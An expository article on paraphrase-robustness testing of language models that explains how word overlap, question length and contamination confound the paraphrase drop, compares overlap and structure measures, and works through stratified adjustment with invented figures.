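# Word overlap and question length as confounds in tests of robustness to paraphrase

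## What a paraphrase test measures

A paraphrase test checks whether a language model still answers a question correctly when the question is reworded. Researchers compare models mainly through benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A benchmark normally includes only one wording of each question, but people ask the same question in many different ways, so a good score on one wording may not carry over to the others.

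Scores often fall when questions are paraphrased. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025, *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*) took nearly 53,000 multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks, had a language model write five new versions of each, and gave them to 34 models. On every benchmark, most models scored lower when the new versions were included, although the ranking of the models hardly changed.

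The cause of such a fall in accuracy is harder to establish, because the reworded question may share few words with the original and may also be longer. Either difference could be a confounder (a factor that creates or distorts the apparent link between rewording and accuracy) or a mediator (a factor through which rewording affects accuracy).

### The procedure

The test starts from a benchmark question and its reference answer. The question as it stands in the benchmark is the original, and a reworded question meant to ask for the same thing is a paraphrase. A person or another language model writes the paraphrase. The model under test then answers both versions, and the researcher marks both answers against the same reference answer, on the assumption that it still fits. The result is the paraphrase drop:

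paraphrase drop = accuracy on the originals − accuracy on their paraphrases

The change in accuracy under paraphrase is measured in percentage points. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 solved 94.0% of a sample of school mathematics problems in their original wording and 89.7% on average across paraphrases, a drop of 4.3 points.

Those figures come from *Same Question, Different Answers*, in which Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. They prompted a model to reword each question with a cue, such as reordering the clauses or adopting a casual tone. They discarded a paraphrase if the words it shared with the original made up 80% or more of the shorter text. They also prompted a model to judge whether the two versions asked the same thing, and used a separate program to check that each version implied the other. They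 switched off random sampling in the models being tested so that any change of answer would come from the wording rather than chance.

Checks of this kind remove some paraphrases, so the paraphrase drop is meaningful only when the original and paraphrase accuracies refer to the same questions. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of which first action models choose when a living subject and an object are both at stake, describes rewording 285 prompts, screening the results with two judge models, and comparing 262 matched pairs. If the missing prompts had been unusual, comparing the 262 paraphrases with all 285 originals could have shown a difference that had nothing to do with wording.

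### Accuracy and consistency

Wording can make a difference even when the drop is zero. The invented figures below show how a model might answer 100 questions, each in two versions.

| | Paraphrase right | Paraphrase wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original right | 60 | 10 | 70 |
| Original wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Accuracy is 70% on both versions of the questions, so the paraphrase drop is zero. But 20 answers flip, ten from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right. The drop reflects only the difference between these two counts, so flips in opposite directions cancel out.

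Consistency is the agreement between a model's answers to different wordings. *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) defines it as the probability that a model gets two paraphrases of the same problem either both right or both wrong. In the table, consistency is 80%. When each problem has several paraphrases, consistency is the average of θ² + (1 − θ)² over all problems, where θ is the share of a problem's paraphrases that the model gets right.

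They illustrate the point with three models, each with an accuracy of 80%. The first gets every wording right on some problems and every wording wrong on the rest, so its consistency is 1 and none of its errors depend on phrasing. The second gets four wordings in five right on every problem. Its consistency is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, the lowest possible at that accuracy, and all of its errors probably come from phrasing. The third lies in between, where they expect real models to be.

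Other studies measure consistency differently, so their figures are not interchangeable. *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025) is a benchmark of multiple-choice questions, each in three wordings. Its consistency score takes the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across the three wordings, averages it over all items and converts the average to a logarithmic scale on which higher is steadier. On the general-knowledge items, Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.19 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 3.43, which correspond to average deviations of about 0.22 and 0.09. Choi kept only items that Llama-3.1-8B reliably answered correctly in one or two of the three wordings, so the scores can rank models on fragile questions but are little help in estimating how common such questions are.

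Faghih and colleagues compare a model's result on the original wording of a question with its most frequent result across all the wordings. On factual questions they label each result correct, incorrect or not attempted, so a switch from a wrong answer to "I don't know" counts as a disagreement. For one small model, Qwen-3 1.7B, the two results differed on 23.12% of one set of factual questions, though accuracy was unchanged. On the other factual set they differed on 21.83% of questions. The model was right on only 1.1% of the originals and 0.6% by majority across wordings, so fewer than 2% of the questions can have moved between right and wrong, and nearly all the disagreements were between a wrong answer and no attempt.

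A model can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a model that always picks the first option is perfectly consistent, but most of its answers are wrong. Lunardi and colleagues found that among models with up to 15 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), the more consistent ones tended to be less accurate, with a correlation of −0.51. Among larger models, the more consistent ones tended to be more accurate, with a correlation of +0.79.

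### What a rewording changes

*SPENCE* (Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives "How many singers do we have?" and "How many singers are recorded in the database?" as a pair of paraphrases. The task is text-to-SQL, also written NL2SQL. A model receives a question in ordinary language and the database's schema, which lists its tables and columns, and has to write a query in SQL, the standard language for searching databases. The usual score is execution accuracy, the share of generated queries that return the same result as the reference query when both run on the same database.

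The two questions have three words in common. The second is two words longer and has a different grammatical structure. One may also be more familiar to a model, since its training data could include that sentence and not the other. The meanings may also differ slightly. In a database that several talent agencies share, "we have" would refer to fewer singers than "are recorded".

A model's accuracy can depend heavily on whether a question's wording is familiar. *Ask me in your own words* (Hudson and Al Moubayed, 2021) tested an earlier generation of models that had learned each task under one fixed question. One model scored 86.4% at judging whether a sentence was positive or negative when it received the usual question, but 23.4% when it received paraphrases of it. After training with varied wordings, it scored 84.6% on paraphrases. The task was no easier than before, so the original model's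 skill had evidently depended on the wording it was trained with.

The main difficulty is that these differences tend to occur together. When Srikanth and colleagues compared human and machine paraphrases, the model they tested was less consistent on the human ones in three of four datasets. The human paraphrases were further from the originals in vocabulary, in sentence structure and, by an automatic measure, in meaning. Any of these three differences could explain the lower consistency, and the comparison alone cannot separate their effects.

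### Two errors of attribution

A paraphrase can change what a question asks, which Faghih and colleagues call "meaning drift". If accuracy drops as a result, the drop can be wrongly blamed on surface form (the words, length and structure of the question). Suppose that 10 paraphrases out of 100 ask for something slightly different, and that the model answers each of them correctly as reworded. Scoring against the old reference answers may count all ten as wrong and lower accuracy by as much as 10 points, although the model made no mistake. This can happen with paraphrases written by people as well as by machines. Hudson and Al Moubayed rejected 20.3% of the paraphrases submitted by paid volunteers because they were not paraphrases of the original.

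A researcher may also make the opposite error and conclude that the model never understood the question, or that it had memorised the benchmark, when it did worse only because the paraphrases were longer or had lost a few helpful words. Most of the accepted paraphrases in Hudson and Al Moubayed's collection were longer than the originals. A model that does worse on long questions in general will do worse on paraphrases like these, even if it has never seen the benchmark and understands both versions equally well.

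Choi reads inconsistent answers as a sign that models rely on surface patterns and memorised phrasings, but a spread in accuracy across three wordings does not show why accuracy varied. Lunardi and colleagues noticed that more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks and conjectured that memorisation was the cause. The correlation was −0.33 across six benchmarks and not statistically significant.

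A model that had only memorised the original wordings should lose correct answers under paraphrase and gain hardly any. Faghih and colleagues saw many answers change from right to wrong and many from wrong to right, and argue that sensitivity to wording can therefore be mistaken for memorisation. Their result counts against memorisation as the whole explanation, but some items may still have been memorised.

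### Three kinds of overlap

"Overlap" can mean the words a paraphrase shares with its original, with the text a model needs to answer the question, or with the model's training data. Replacing a single word can reduce all three. In an example from Safarzadeh and colleagues, a database has a table named "Student", and a question about students is reworded to ask about learners. The paraphrase shares one fewer word with the original, no longer names the table, and no longer matches any copy of the original that the model may have read in training.

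Overlap with the original is the easiest to measure, often as Jaccard similarity, the share of all the distinct words in the two texts that occur in both. If low overlap caused the drop in accuracy, accuracy would fall as overlap fell, and the model would do about equally well on two paraphrases with the same overlap, however different their sentence structure. But the model does not see the original while it answers the paraphrase, so low overlap can only affect it through something else, such as a lost link to the table name, an unfamiliar phrasing or a changed meaning.

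Overlap with the source text (the passage, document or schema that holds what the model needs) can affect the answer directly, because the model reads both texts. If losing this overlap caused the drop, the drop would occur mainly in paraphrases that replace words found in the source. Models should do better on paraphrases that add words from the source than on the original questions. For example, changing "pupils" to "students" would help with the database above, even though it lowers overlap with the original question. The drop should also disappear where there is no source text. Choi kept only questions without an accompanying passage, so lost overlap with a passage cannot explain the inconsistency there, although the answer options still offer words to match.

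Contamination, the exposure of a model to benchmark items during training, can inflate the model's score. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) distinguishes exact contamination, where the test item itself is in the training data, from syntactic contamination, where a reworded version is. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work that counts even a synonym swap or a translation as contamination. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) checks for word-for-word overlap by splitting each test item into overlapping 50-character strings and calculating the proportion that occur in a body of training text. It classes an item as clean if the proportion is below 20% and dirty if it is 80% or more.

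If memory of the exact wording drove the drop, the drop would be large for items the model had seen in training and close to zero for items written afterwards, and losses would clearly outnumber gains. But the effect of exposure need not depend on the exact wording. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, trained a model on half of a reasoning benchmark, using either exact copies of the items or items with the same content in different words. Accuracy on the original items rose by about 20 points in both cases, including on the half the model had not trained on.

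On a set of short programming tasks, exact copies did raise accuracy more than reworded ones, by 17 points against 9 on the items used in training. Paraphrasing should remove only the part of a gain that depends on exact wording, so a contaminated model could keep much of its inflated score on a paraphrase test. Searches for matching strings can also miss reworded copies. No single filter that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than about 6.5% of the reworded duplicates they had found in real training data.

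## How word overlap and length are measured

To test whether lower word overlap or added length explains a drop in accuracy on paraphrased questions, a researcher needs to measure both. There are several ways to measure each, and they can rank the same paraphrases differently. Accuracy may therefore appear to fall as word overlap falls under one measure but not under another.

### Jaccard similarity

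Jaccard similarity, a common measure of lexical (word) overlap, divides the number of distinct words that two texts share by the number in both together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

A is the set of words in the original, and B is the set of words in the paraphrase. The score is 0 if the texts share no words and 1 if they use exactly the same words.

Safarzadeh and colleagues give an example from Spider, one of the text-to-SQL benchmarks in their study. The original question is "What are all distinct countries where singers above age 20 are from?" It has 12 words but 11 different ones, because "are" occurs twice. The table shows four of its paraphrases. The paraphrase rank runs from 1 (closest to the original in grammatical structure) to 10 (furthest).

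| Rank | Paraphrase | Distinct words | Shared / all | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | What are the unique countries of singers who are older than 20? | 11 | 5 / 17 | 0.29 |
| 4 | Can you list the different countries represented by singers with an age greater than 20? | 15 | 4 / 22 | 0.18 |
| 8 | From how many unique countries do singers with an age greater than 20 hail? | 14 | 5 / 20 | 0.25 |
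| 9 | Which unique countries are associated with singers aged over 20? | 10 | 4 / 17 | 0.24 |

The rank 3 paraphrase shares "what", "are", "countries", "singers" and "20" with the original. The rank 8 paraphrase shares "from", "countries", "singers", "age" and "20". Their scores are close, but the rank 8 paraphrase asks for the number of countries, while the original asks for a list of them. The rank 4 paraphrase asks for the same list as the original but has the lowest score of the four.

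A Jaccard score is lower than the share of words a paraphrase keeps, because each replacement removes a shared word and also adds a new one to the total. If both texts have n distinct words and the paraphrase replaces k of them, the score is (n − k)/(n + k). Replacing 4 words out of 12 gives 8/16, or 0.50, although the paraphrase keeps two thirds of the words. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a study of models that grade other models' answers, reports an average Jaccard similarity of 0.38 between differently worded grading instructions. At that score, two instructions with the same number of distinct words share about 55% of them. The same instructions scored 0.93 on embedding similarity, an automatic estimate of closeness in meaning.

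### Unequal lengths

Jaccard similarity also depends on length. It cannot exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger one. The rank 4 paraphrase has 15 distinct words and the original has 11, so their score could not exceed 11/15, or 0.73, even if the paraphrase kept every word of the original. For a paraphrase with 30 distinct words, the limit would be 0.37. Long paraphrases therefore tend to have low scores, and an apparent effect of overlap on accuracy may partly be an effect of length.

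The score also depends on the length of the original question. Replacing one word in a question of five distinct words gives a score of 0.67, but replacing one in a question of twenty gives 0.90.

The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared words by the size of the smaller set. A paraphrase that keeps every word of the original scores 1, however many words it adds. The rank 3 and rank 8 paraphrases both score 5/11, or 0.45, so the gap between their Jaccard scores comes entirely from the three extra distinct words in the rank 8 paraphrase.

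Researchers sometimes report the overlap coefficient to check whether unequal set sizes explain a low Jaccard score. Zhen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Chinese-Language Generative Search Engines Cite and Surface?*, compared the websites that four AI assistants cited in their apps with those they cited in their web versions. The calculation is the same for websites as for words. For Qwen, which cited an average of 12.0 different sites on the web and 7.4 in the app, the Jaccard similarity was 0.19 and the overlap coefficient was 0.43. When they cut the longer list to the length of the shorter one, keeping the most frequently cited sites, the Jaccard similarity was still 0.19, so unequal size was not the main reason for the low score. For Doubao, the overlap coefficient was much higher than the Jaccard similarity (0.79 against 0.51) because the smaller set of sites was largely contained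 in the larger one.

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) used the same check on lists of genes that three models selected from a table of statistics. Both measures ranked the models in the same order.

However, the overlap coefficient does not register additions. Adding "excluding France" to the singers question could change the answer, but the score would still be 1. Faghih and colleagues' 80% filter is a cut-off on this coefficient, so it removes a paraphrase that repeats the original and adds a long clause. A cut-off on Jaccard similarity might let that paraphrase through.

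### What counts as a word

The Jaccard formula does not specify how to divide a text into words. The table below shows how that choice affects the scores for three of the paraphrases. Each row after the first changes one part of the first row's rule.

| Rule | Rank 3 | Rank 8 | Rank 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case, no punctuation | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.24 |
| Original capitals | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.24 |
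| Punctuation attached to words | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Dictionary forms of words | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.31 |
| No common function words | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.38 |

The rank 8 paraphrase begins with "From" and the original ends with "from". A case-sensitive program wrongly treats these as different words, and a program that splits text only at spaces does the same with "20" and "20?".

Lemmatisation, which converts words to their dictionary forms, can turn "aged" into "age". Rank 9 then gains a shared word, and its score changes from the lowest of the three to the highest. However, lemmatisation does not match every pair of related words. *PARAPHRASUS* (2024), a benchmark for programs that detect paraphrases, includes "Behavioral problems" and "Problems behaving", whose dictionary forms "behavioral" and "behave" are still different words.

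Many programs also leave out stop words, common words such as "the", "are" and "with". Leaving them out makes rank 8 the closest paraphrase, partly because the omitted words include "how" and "many", which turn a request for a list into a request for a number.

Another option is to compare a language model's tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. If a model splits "aged" into "age" and "d", the score for rank 9 rises from 0.24 to 0.29. Another model may split the word differently or not at all, so whole words are the better unit when the same scores must be used for several models.

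These choices can affect an analysis as well as a single score. Safarzadeh and colleagues define A and B as "sets of tokens", which leaves most of the choices open, and they group paraphrases by Jaccard similarity, with groups of 0.0 to 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.4. The rank 8 paraphrase would be in the upper group if the program ignores capitalization, in the lower group if it does not, and in neither if it removes stop words.

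### Word order and negation

Jaccard similarity does not depend on word order. *PARAPHRASUS* pairs "The boy looked up the answer" with "The boy looked the answer up". These sentences have the same meaning, and their Jaccard similarity is 1. "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" also have a similarity of 1, although their meanings differ.

The formula also gives no extra weight to words that change the meaning. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (Wahle, 2025) deletes "not" from the sentence "Do not postpone what you seek to do". The new sentence means the opposite, but it keeps six of the seven distinct words and scores 0.86. A paraphrase from the same work, "Do not delay what you seek to accomplish", scores 0.67. Wahle also treats "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" as paraphrases, but they share no words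 and score 0.

An overlap score therefore does not prove whether the meaning has changed.

### Edit distance and word position

Character edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into another. Some versions also count swapping two neighbouring characters as one edit. The measure is useful for finding typing errors and near-copies but is a poor guide to rewording. Replacing "postpone" with "delay" takes eight edits, while deleting "not" and the space after it takes four. Moving a clause to the start of a sentence can take many edits, because each moved character may count as both a deletion and an insertion.

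Liu and Soh (2022), in *Towards Better Characterization of Paraphrases*, show that two paraphrases can have similar edit distances but reword the original in completely different ways. They propose separate measures for changes in word position and changes in vocabulary.

Word position deviation is the average distance that the shared words move. It is calculated as follows:

1. Give each word a position from 0 for the first word in the sentence to 1 for the last.
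2. For each word that occurs in both sentences, find the difference between its two positions. If it occurs more than once, match each occurrence with the nearest one in the other sentence and take the average. Do this in both directions and keep the larger result.
3. Average the differences over all the shared words.

On the singers question, the rank 3 paraphrase has a deviation of 0.05 and the rank 8 paraphrase 0.26, so this measure separates two paraphrases that have similar Jaccard scores. Most of the gap is due to the word "from", which is last in the original and first in rank 8, so it moves by 1, the largest possible distance. The other four shared words move by 0.07 on average. When two sentences share few words, one word can largely determine the deviation, and when they share none, the deviation is undefined.

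Word position deviation also does not directly measure grammar. Liu and Soh start from the sentence "I keep a glass of water next to my bed when I sleep." A version in the passive voice, with "A glass of water is kept", has a deviation of 0.10, while one that stays in the active voice but begins with "When I sleep" has a deviation of 0.37.

Lexical deviation is 1 minus the Jaccard similarity, calculated on lower-case dictionary forms. Moving "when I sleep" to the front of a sentence and changing nothing else gives 0, and replacing "next to" with "beside" gives 0.23. A high value can mean that two sentences are not really paraphrases. In a widely used collection of sentence pairs from news articles, Liu and Soh found that many pairs with high lexical deviation were not reasonable paraphrases because they contained very different information. Of the 3,900 pairs labelled as paraphrases, 77%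 had at least one name or quantity that did not match.

### Tree edit distance

Comparing the sentences' grammatical trees measures grammatical structure more directly. A dependency tree attaches each word to the word it depends on, such as "singers" to "have" in "How many singers do we have?" Tree edit distance is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one tree into another. *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* (2009) defines it more generally as the lowest total weight of such edits, where some edits can count more than others.

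Safarzadeh and colleagues use tree edit distance to rank their paraphrases. In their worked example, "How many singers do we have?" becomes "How many singers are recorded in the database?" The phrase "how many singers" stays the same, and the edits include substituting "are" for "do" and "recorded" for "have", and inserting "in the database".

The example counts the changes between "have" and "recorded" and between "do" and "are" as edits, although the first two words are both verbs and the second two are both auxiliary verbs. The distance therefore reflects vocabulary as well as structure, and replacing a word with a synonym can increase it even if the grammar stays the same. Comparing only grammatical categories would separate structure from vocabulary more cleanly.

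Tree edit distance also tends to grow with sentence length, because longer sentences have more words to change. *Structural Similarity of Boundary Conditions and an Efficient Local Search Algorithm* (2021), which uses the measure to find conflicts between goals, points out that a distance of 5 is large for trees with 10 nodes and small for trees with 1,000. The usual remedy is to normalise the distance by dividing it by some measure of the trees' size.

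Normalising does not fully remove the effect of size. *FastKASSIM* (2022) criticises an earlier method that divides the distance by the combined size of the two trees minus 2. Suppose two trees have 20 nodes each and no labels in common. Turning one into the other takes about 20 substitutions, so the normalised distance is 20/38, or 0.53. If one tree has only 5 nodes, the change still takes about 20 edits (5 substitutions and 15 insertions), but the normalised distance is 20/23, or 0.87. The two trees are completely different in both cases, and the second score is higher only because the trees differ in size.

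A rank avoids the problem of comparing distances across questions, but it gives only the order of the paraphrases. Safarzadeh and colleagues list ten paraphrases of a question about schools in Alpine County, with normalised distances from 0.44 to 0.64. The second and third differ by less than 0.003 and the fourth and fifth by 0.056, yet each pair is one rank apart. The paraphrase ranked tenth for one question may also be closer to its original than the one ranked fifth for another.

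### Length

The simplest measure of length is the number of words, which is the same for every model. The number of tokens is closer to what a model processes, but it depends on the model. Replacing a common word with a rare synonym can add tokens without adding words, because models often split rare words into several parts.

A researcher also has to decide whether to measure a paraphrase's length or its change in length from the original. In the Alpine County example, the closest paraphrase has 12 words and the most distant has 16, the same as the original. The number of words in each version matters if models do worse on long questions in general. But a paraphrase drop compares two versions of the same question, so the researcher needs the change in length to explain it.

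The change in length can be measured as a difference or a ratio. Four extra words increase a 6-word question by 67% and a 40-word question by 10%. A difference suits the hypothesis that each extra word adds about the same difficulty, while a ratio suits the hypothesis that extra words matter more in a short question. Percentages are awkward to average because doubling a text is a change of +100% and halving it is a change of −50%. The logarithm of the ratio gives these two changes the same size with opposite signs.

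A measure of length change should show whether the paraphrase is shorter or longer than the original. Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024), in *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, use the absolute difference in the number of tokens, so a paraphrase with four fewer tokens gets the same value as one with four more. If shorter versions helped a model and longer versions harmed it, the two effects could cancel out in a correlation. They describe their measure as counting tokens added, removed or changed, but the formula includes only the net difference in length. The singers question and its rank 3 paraphrase have 12 words each, so a word-based version of the formula gives 0, although more than half of the distinct words are different.

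An average can hide changes in both directions too. Wang and Spitz (2024), in *Quantifying the Risks of Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity*, measured the percentage change in word count when four writing assistants and four language models rephrased 819 paragraphs. One assistant, Wordtune, shortened the texts by 9% on average and another, Rephrase, lengthened them by 9%, so an average over those two tools would show almost no change. The language models tended to shorten the texts, and their output varied much more in length than the writing assistants' output did. Hudson and Al Moubayed's volunteers mostly lengthened the texts they paraphrased, so paraphrasing does not always change length in the same direction.

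In text-to-SQL, the question may be only a small part of the prompt, which also contains the database schema. Adding four words may make the question much longer but barely change the length of the whole prompt. A study of whether long prompts reduce accuracy should count the words in both the question and the schema, while a study of wording needs to count only those in the question.

### Choosing a measure

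Jaccard similarity on lower-case words is a reasonable starting point for measuring overlap with the original, and the overlap coefficient is a useful check when lengths differ. Jaccard similarity is a poor choice for overlap with the source text, which is usually much longer than the question. A question with 11 distinct words and a passage with 300 could not score above 0.04, even if the passage contained every word of the question. The proportion of the question's words that also occur in the source does not have this limit.

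For database questions, counting the table and column names that appear in the question is more informative still. The database in the singers example has a table called "singer" with columns "Country" and "Age". After lemmatisation, the original question and the rank 8 paraphrase contain all three names, but rank 3 contains only two because it replaces "age" with "older". Rank 3 is closer to the original by Jaccard similarity, but it gives the model fewer words to match with the schema. If missing schema words caused errors, a researcher who measured only overlap with the original would wrongly expect rank 8 to be harder than rank 3.

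A measure of overlap with training data must account for word order, because a model may have memorised an exact sentence. Matching long strings of characters, as *Infini-gram mini* does, suits this better than comparing sets of words.

Of these measures, normalised tree edit distance captures sentence structure most directly, provided the trees contain grammatical categories and not words. Word position deviation is easier to calculate and does not need a parser, but it is better at detecting whether a paraphrase has moved parts of the sentence than whether it has changed the grammar.

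## How to adjust for overlap and length, and what adjustment can show

Suppose a model answers 76% of lightly reworded questions correctly and 64% of heavily reworded ones, and the heavily reworded questions also share fewer words with the originals. To find out whether sentence structure caused the 12-point gap, a researcher can adjust for overlap by comparing paraphrases that have about the same overlap. If the gap then disappears, whether that means structure doesn't matter depends on why structure and overlap changed together, which the researcher can't learn from the accuracy figures.

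### Confounders and mediators

Overlap is a confounder if a third factor changed both the structure and the words. For example, a researcher might ask a language model for cautious and free paraphrases. When the model paraphrases freely, it rearranges the sentence and, separately, replaces words. If replacing words makes questions harder, accuracy will be lower on the free paraphrases even if their structure is harmless. Adjusting for overlap then removes a false effect of structure.

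Overlap is a mediator if the new structure itself changed the words. "Who directed the film?" becomes "By whom was the film directed?" in the passive voice. The passive keeps "directed", "the" and "film" but needs "by", "whom" and "was", so the Jaccard similarity is 3/7, or 0.43. If a model fails on the second version because of its unusual opening, the change of structure caused the failure, and adjusting for overlap would remove part of a real effect.

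Yu, Zoh and colleagues (2024) note in *Misstatements, misperceptions, and mistakes in controlling for covariates in observational research* that "confounder" has several definitions that do not all agree. One they quote defines a confounder as a member of a minimal set of variables that, when adjusted for together, remove the bias. Under that definition, whether overlap is a confounder depends on which effect the researcher wants to estimate.

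Length can also be either a mediator or a confounder. The passive question above is longer because its grammar requires more words, so length is a mediator in that case. If a writer who restructures questions also tends to begin them with "Could you please tell me", the extra length comes from a separate habit and is a possible confounder.

Features of the original question are easier to classify. They exist before anyone rewords it, so they cannot be mediators. For example, a question with several conditions may be harder to answer and may also give a writer more clauses to rearrange. Comparing paraphrases of the same question removes this confounder without measuring it.

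*Confounding in Studies on Metacognition*, which concerns research on how people monitor their own thinking, warns that adjusting for a variable merely because it correlates with the effect of interest may introduce bias instead of removing it. Jaccard similarity carries this risk because it is a collider, a variable that two others both influence. Restructuring a sentence and replacing its vocabulary can both lower it.

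Suppose two paraphrases each replace 4 of an original question's 12 distinct words, so both have an overlap score of 0.50. The first keeps the original structure and replaces four nouns and verbs. The second changes the structure, which accounts for three of its replacements, and replaces only one noun. The second therefore keeps more of the content words, even though the overlap is equal. If losing content words harms the model's performance, a comparison at equal overlap will make restructuring look less harmful than it is, and may even make it look helpful.

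### A paraphrase as a bundled treatment

Political scientists face the same problem when they test how people respond to texts. Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, use the term "latent treatment" for a feature that a researcher can change only by changing the text, such as the negative tone of a campaign advertisement. Making the advertisement negative may also change its length, its complexity or how much it discusses policy, and readers see all these changes together.

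Randomly assigning texts to readers ensures that the people who read each text are similar, but it does not separate the effects of the several ways in which the texts differ. In an invented example from Fong and Grimmer, negative advertisements lower turnout by 8 percentage points on average. A simple comparison gives a drop of 10.7 points because negative advertisements also differ from others in how often they focus on policy, which affects turnout too.

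Fong and Grimmer show that the simple comparison is correct if the unmeasured features either are independent of the feature of interest or have no average effect on the outcome. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) relies on a similar assumption, also because analysts can usually randomise only whole texts. Researchers often leave such assumptions untested. Fong and Grimmer reviewed 29 survey experiments from two leading journals and found that in 66% of them another feature of the text could account for the effect.

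Sentence structure is a latent treatment in this sense. Unlike a survey, a paraphrase test can have the same model answer every wording of a question in separate sessions, so differences between readers don't affect the comparison. The comparison gives a clean estimate of the effect of the whole rewording, but it does not isolate the effect of structure.

Fong and Grimmer recommend measuring and adjusting for features that are common in the texts and likely to affect the outcome, but not for consequences of the treatment. Their example is tone. A negative advertisement usually has a negative tone because it is negative, so adjusting for tone would remove part of what the researcher wants to study. By the same reasoning, "by" and "was" are part of the passive voice, but a synonym for "film" is a separate choice. A Jaccard score computed without stop words is therefore a better candidate for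 adjustment than one that includes them, although it misses changes such as "which" to "how many".

A researcher who thinks of a possible confounder after a text experiment can still measure it if it is visible in the text, as lost table names and added clauses are. This helps less with contamination, because nothing in a question shows whether the model was trained on it.

The usual statistical methods for mediators do not apply to texts. In a drug trial, two patients can take the same dose and end up with different blood pressures. But a given paraphrase has the same overlap and length for every model, and nobody can change its overlap without changing the sentence. Any estimate of the effect of structure at fixed overlap therefore always compares different sentences.

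A result from a single rewording may also depend on its other features. Fong and Grimmer suggest using many texts for each version of the treatment, so that incidental features vary. For a paraphrase test, this means writing several passive and several active versions of each question, with different vocabulary.

### Which effect to estimate

The total effect of rewording is the change in accuracy when everything that normally changes with the wording is allowed to change. It measures how much accuracy users lose when they phrase questions in their own way, and it needs no adjustment for overlap or length. If heavily reworded questions are harder because they are longer, that loss of accuracy still affects users.

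The effect of structure at fixed overlap and length is narrower. Estimating it means comparing near and far paraphrases of similar length that keep about the same share of the original words. A linguist who wants to know whether a model has trouble with passives or reordered clauses would need this comparison.

If a researcher suspects that the model has memorised the original wording, adjusting for word overlap removes part of the effect they are looking for. On that hypothesis, the model does well when a question resembles a sentence it has seen and worse as the resemblance fades. Overlap with the original is one measure of that resemblance, so reduced overlap is part of how rewording would cause the model to fail. Adjusting for it compares paraphrases that are equally close to the original in vocabulary, which leaves only the part of the effect that depends on word order and structure.

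Adjusting for overlap cannot show whether a model has memorised the benchmark. The model could have memorised it even if the effect of structure disappears after adjustment. If the effect persists, the new structures could be harder to interpret even for a model with no memory of the benchmark. A more direct test of memorisation is to compare the drop in performance on questions in the model's training data with the drop on similar questions that were not in it.

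| Question | Comparison | Adjust for overlap with the original? |
|---|---|---|
| How much accuracy do users lose by rewording? | Originals and paraphrases | No |
| Does structure matter apart from vocabulary? | Near and far paraphrases with similar overlap and length | Yes, preferably without function words |
| Has the model memorised the wording? | The drop on seen and unseen questions | No |
| Do lost table or column names cause errors? | Paraphrases that keep and lose those names | No; adjust for structure and length |

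### A worked example of stratification

The simplest adjustment is stratification. The researcher divides the paraphrases into groups, or strata, with similar overlap and compares near and far paraphrases within each group. All the figures below are invented.

A model answers 80% of high-overlap paraphrases correctly and 60% of low-overlap ones, whatever their structure. Among paraphrases with a structure near the original, 80% have high overlap. Among the far ones, only 20% do. The overall accuracies are:

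near: 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 76%

far: 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 60% = 64%

In case A in the table, the 12-point gap comes entirely from the mix of high- and low-overlap items. Both kinds of paraphrase score 80% in the high-overlap stratum and 60% in the low-overlap stratum. Cases B and C keep the same mix and change the accuracy of the far paraphrases.

| Case | High overlap: near, far | Low overlap: near, far | Overall: near, far | Overall gap |
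|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80%, 80% | 60%, 60% | 76%, 64% | 12 points |
| B | 80%, 74% | 60%, 54% | 76%, 58% | 18 points |
| C | 80%, 80% | 60%, 50% | 76%, 56% | 20 points |

In case B, far paraphrases do 6 points worse in both strata. The adjusted gap is therefore 6 points, and the other 12 points of the overall gap come from the mix, as before.

Case C has no single adjusted gap because the effect of structure depends on the level of overlap, which is called an interaction. Structure makes no difference at high overlap but lowers scores by 10 points at low overlap. The average of these two gaps depends on how they are weighted. The adjusted gap is 2 points with the mix of high and low overlap found among near paraphrases, and 8 points with the mix found among far paraphrases. Reporting the gap at each level of overlap is more informative than either average.

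The calculation is the same whether overlap is a confounder or a mediator, so the adjusted gap of zero in Case A fits three explanations. Free rewriting may have changed structure and vocabulary separately, with only the vocabulary changes lowering performance. The new structures may instead have forced the words to change, so that structure lowered performance entirely through vocabulary. Or the model may recognise memorised questions as long as most of their words are kept.

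Small strata make accuracy estimates imprecise. If 20 of a study's 100 far paraphrases have high overlap, a single answer changes the accuracy in that stratum by 5 percentage points. If none of them have high overlap, the data contain no comparison at that level, and no method of adjustment can supply one.

Adjustment can also make an association stronger. *Fluency and Faithfulness in Human and Machine Literary Translation* (Griebel and Underwood, 2026) compared two automatic scores for translated paragraphs from 106 novels. One measured how closely the grammar resembled English originals, and the other estimated how well the translation kept the meaning. The correlation between the scores was −0.037 before adjustment for paragraph length and −0.083 after. Longer paragraphs tended to score lower on both, with correlations of −0.16 and −0.26. That shared tendency alone would produce a positive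 correlation of about 0.04 (the product of the two), which partly offset the negative correlation before adjustment.

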